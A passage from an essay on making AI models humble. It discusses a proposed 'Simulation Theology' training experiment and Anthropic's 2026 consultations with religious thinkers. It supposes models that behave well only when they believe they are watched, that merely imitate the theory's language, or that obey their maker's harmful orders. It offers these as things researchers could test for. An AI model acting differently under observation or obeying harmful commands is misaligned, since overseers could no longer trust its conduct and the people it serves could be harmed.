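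Habdank reports no results, because nobody had trained a model on Simulation Theology when he wrote. He proposes comparing nine versions of the same model. One gets no further training, and another gets ordinary safety training. Four are each trained on a single part of the theory: the observer, a threat of punishment, dependence on human welfare, or a plain statement that human flourishing matters. The last three are trained on the full theory, an equally elaborate but irrelevant cosmology, and the theory's rules without the story. Habdank would reconsider the theory if any other version did as well as the one trained on all of it.

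He also lists five signs that a model has really taken the theory in:

- It behaves equally well whether or not it sees signs that someone is watching.
- It does so in unfamiliar situations that don't mention the theory.
- Its behaviour changes when researchers change how strongly it believes the theory.
- It resists bad arguments and fake messages from the Optimizer.
- Its internal workings differ from those of a model that only imitates the language.

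These signs would help researchers detect a model that had merely learned to talk about the Optimizer. They are less useful for telling humility from fear, because a frightened model that thinks it is always being watched will also behave the same everywhere. The third sign may even count against humility. If a model stops treating people well as soon as it doubts the theory, its good behaviour depended on the theory. Researchers could test this by training a model on the full theory, then giving it good reasons to abandon it and seeing how it treats people afterwards. A model that had come to care about people should change little.

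### Anthropic's religious advisers

In late March 2026, Anthropic met about 15 religious thinkers to discuss how Claude should behave, according to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*. A meeting in late April included Jewish, Hindu, Mormon, Sikh and Greek Orthodox participants. Those at the March meetings said the aim was to help refine Claude's constitution, the written principles that Anthropic uses in training. Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University who took part, understood that the company couldn't write a rule for every case and wanted to give Claude a general disposition to behave well, which religions have long tried to do with people.

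The magazine reports no measured change in Claude. Green said the participants wondered what to do with the information now that they had it. So we can't yet tell from the consultations whether religious advice makes a model humble or only makes it sound humble. If Anthropic revises the constitution because of them, it could train one copy of Claude on the old text and another on the new, and compare how often each changes its plans after a justified correction.

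Greg Cootsona, who also took part, recalls Anthropic's staff saying, "These questions have become too big for us". Green thinks they were sincere. Carissa Véliz, an ethicist at Oxford, doubts it makes sense to ask whether companies and executives like these are sincere, and suggests judging their conduct and incentives instead. Augustine thought only God could see a person's motives, so he would have some sympathy with her view. It would be a good sign of humility if Anthropic followed advice that costs it money, or gave outsiders the power to overrule it.

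Véliz also worries that religious language gives leaders "more leverage to inspire obedience in followers". The same could happen with a machine. A model does owe whatever good dispositions it has to others, including the engineers who trained it and the people whose writing it learned from. But if its makers teach it that gratitude means doing whatever they want, they put themselves in the place that Augustine reserves for God. To distinguish humble behavior from mere obedience, researchers can have the company itself order the model to do something harmful. A merely obedient model will comply, while one that acts like a humble person should refuse openly and still let the company correct it or switch it off.
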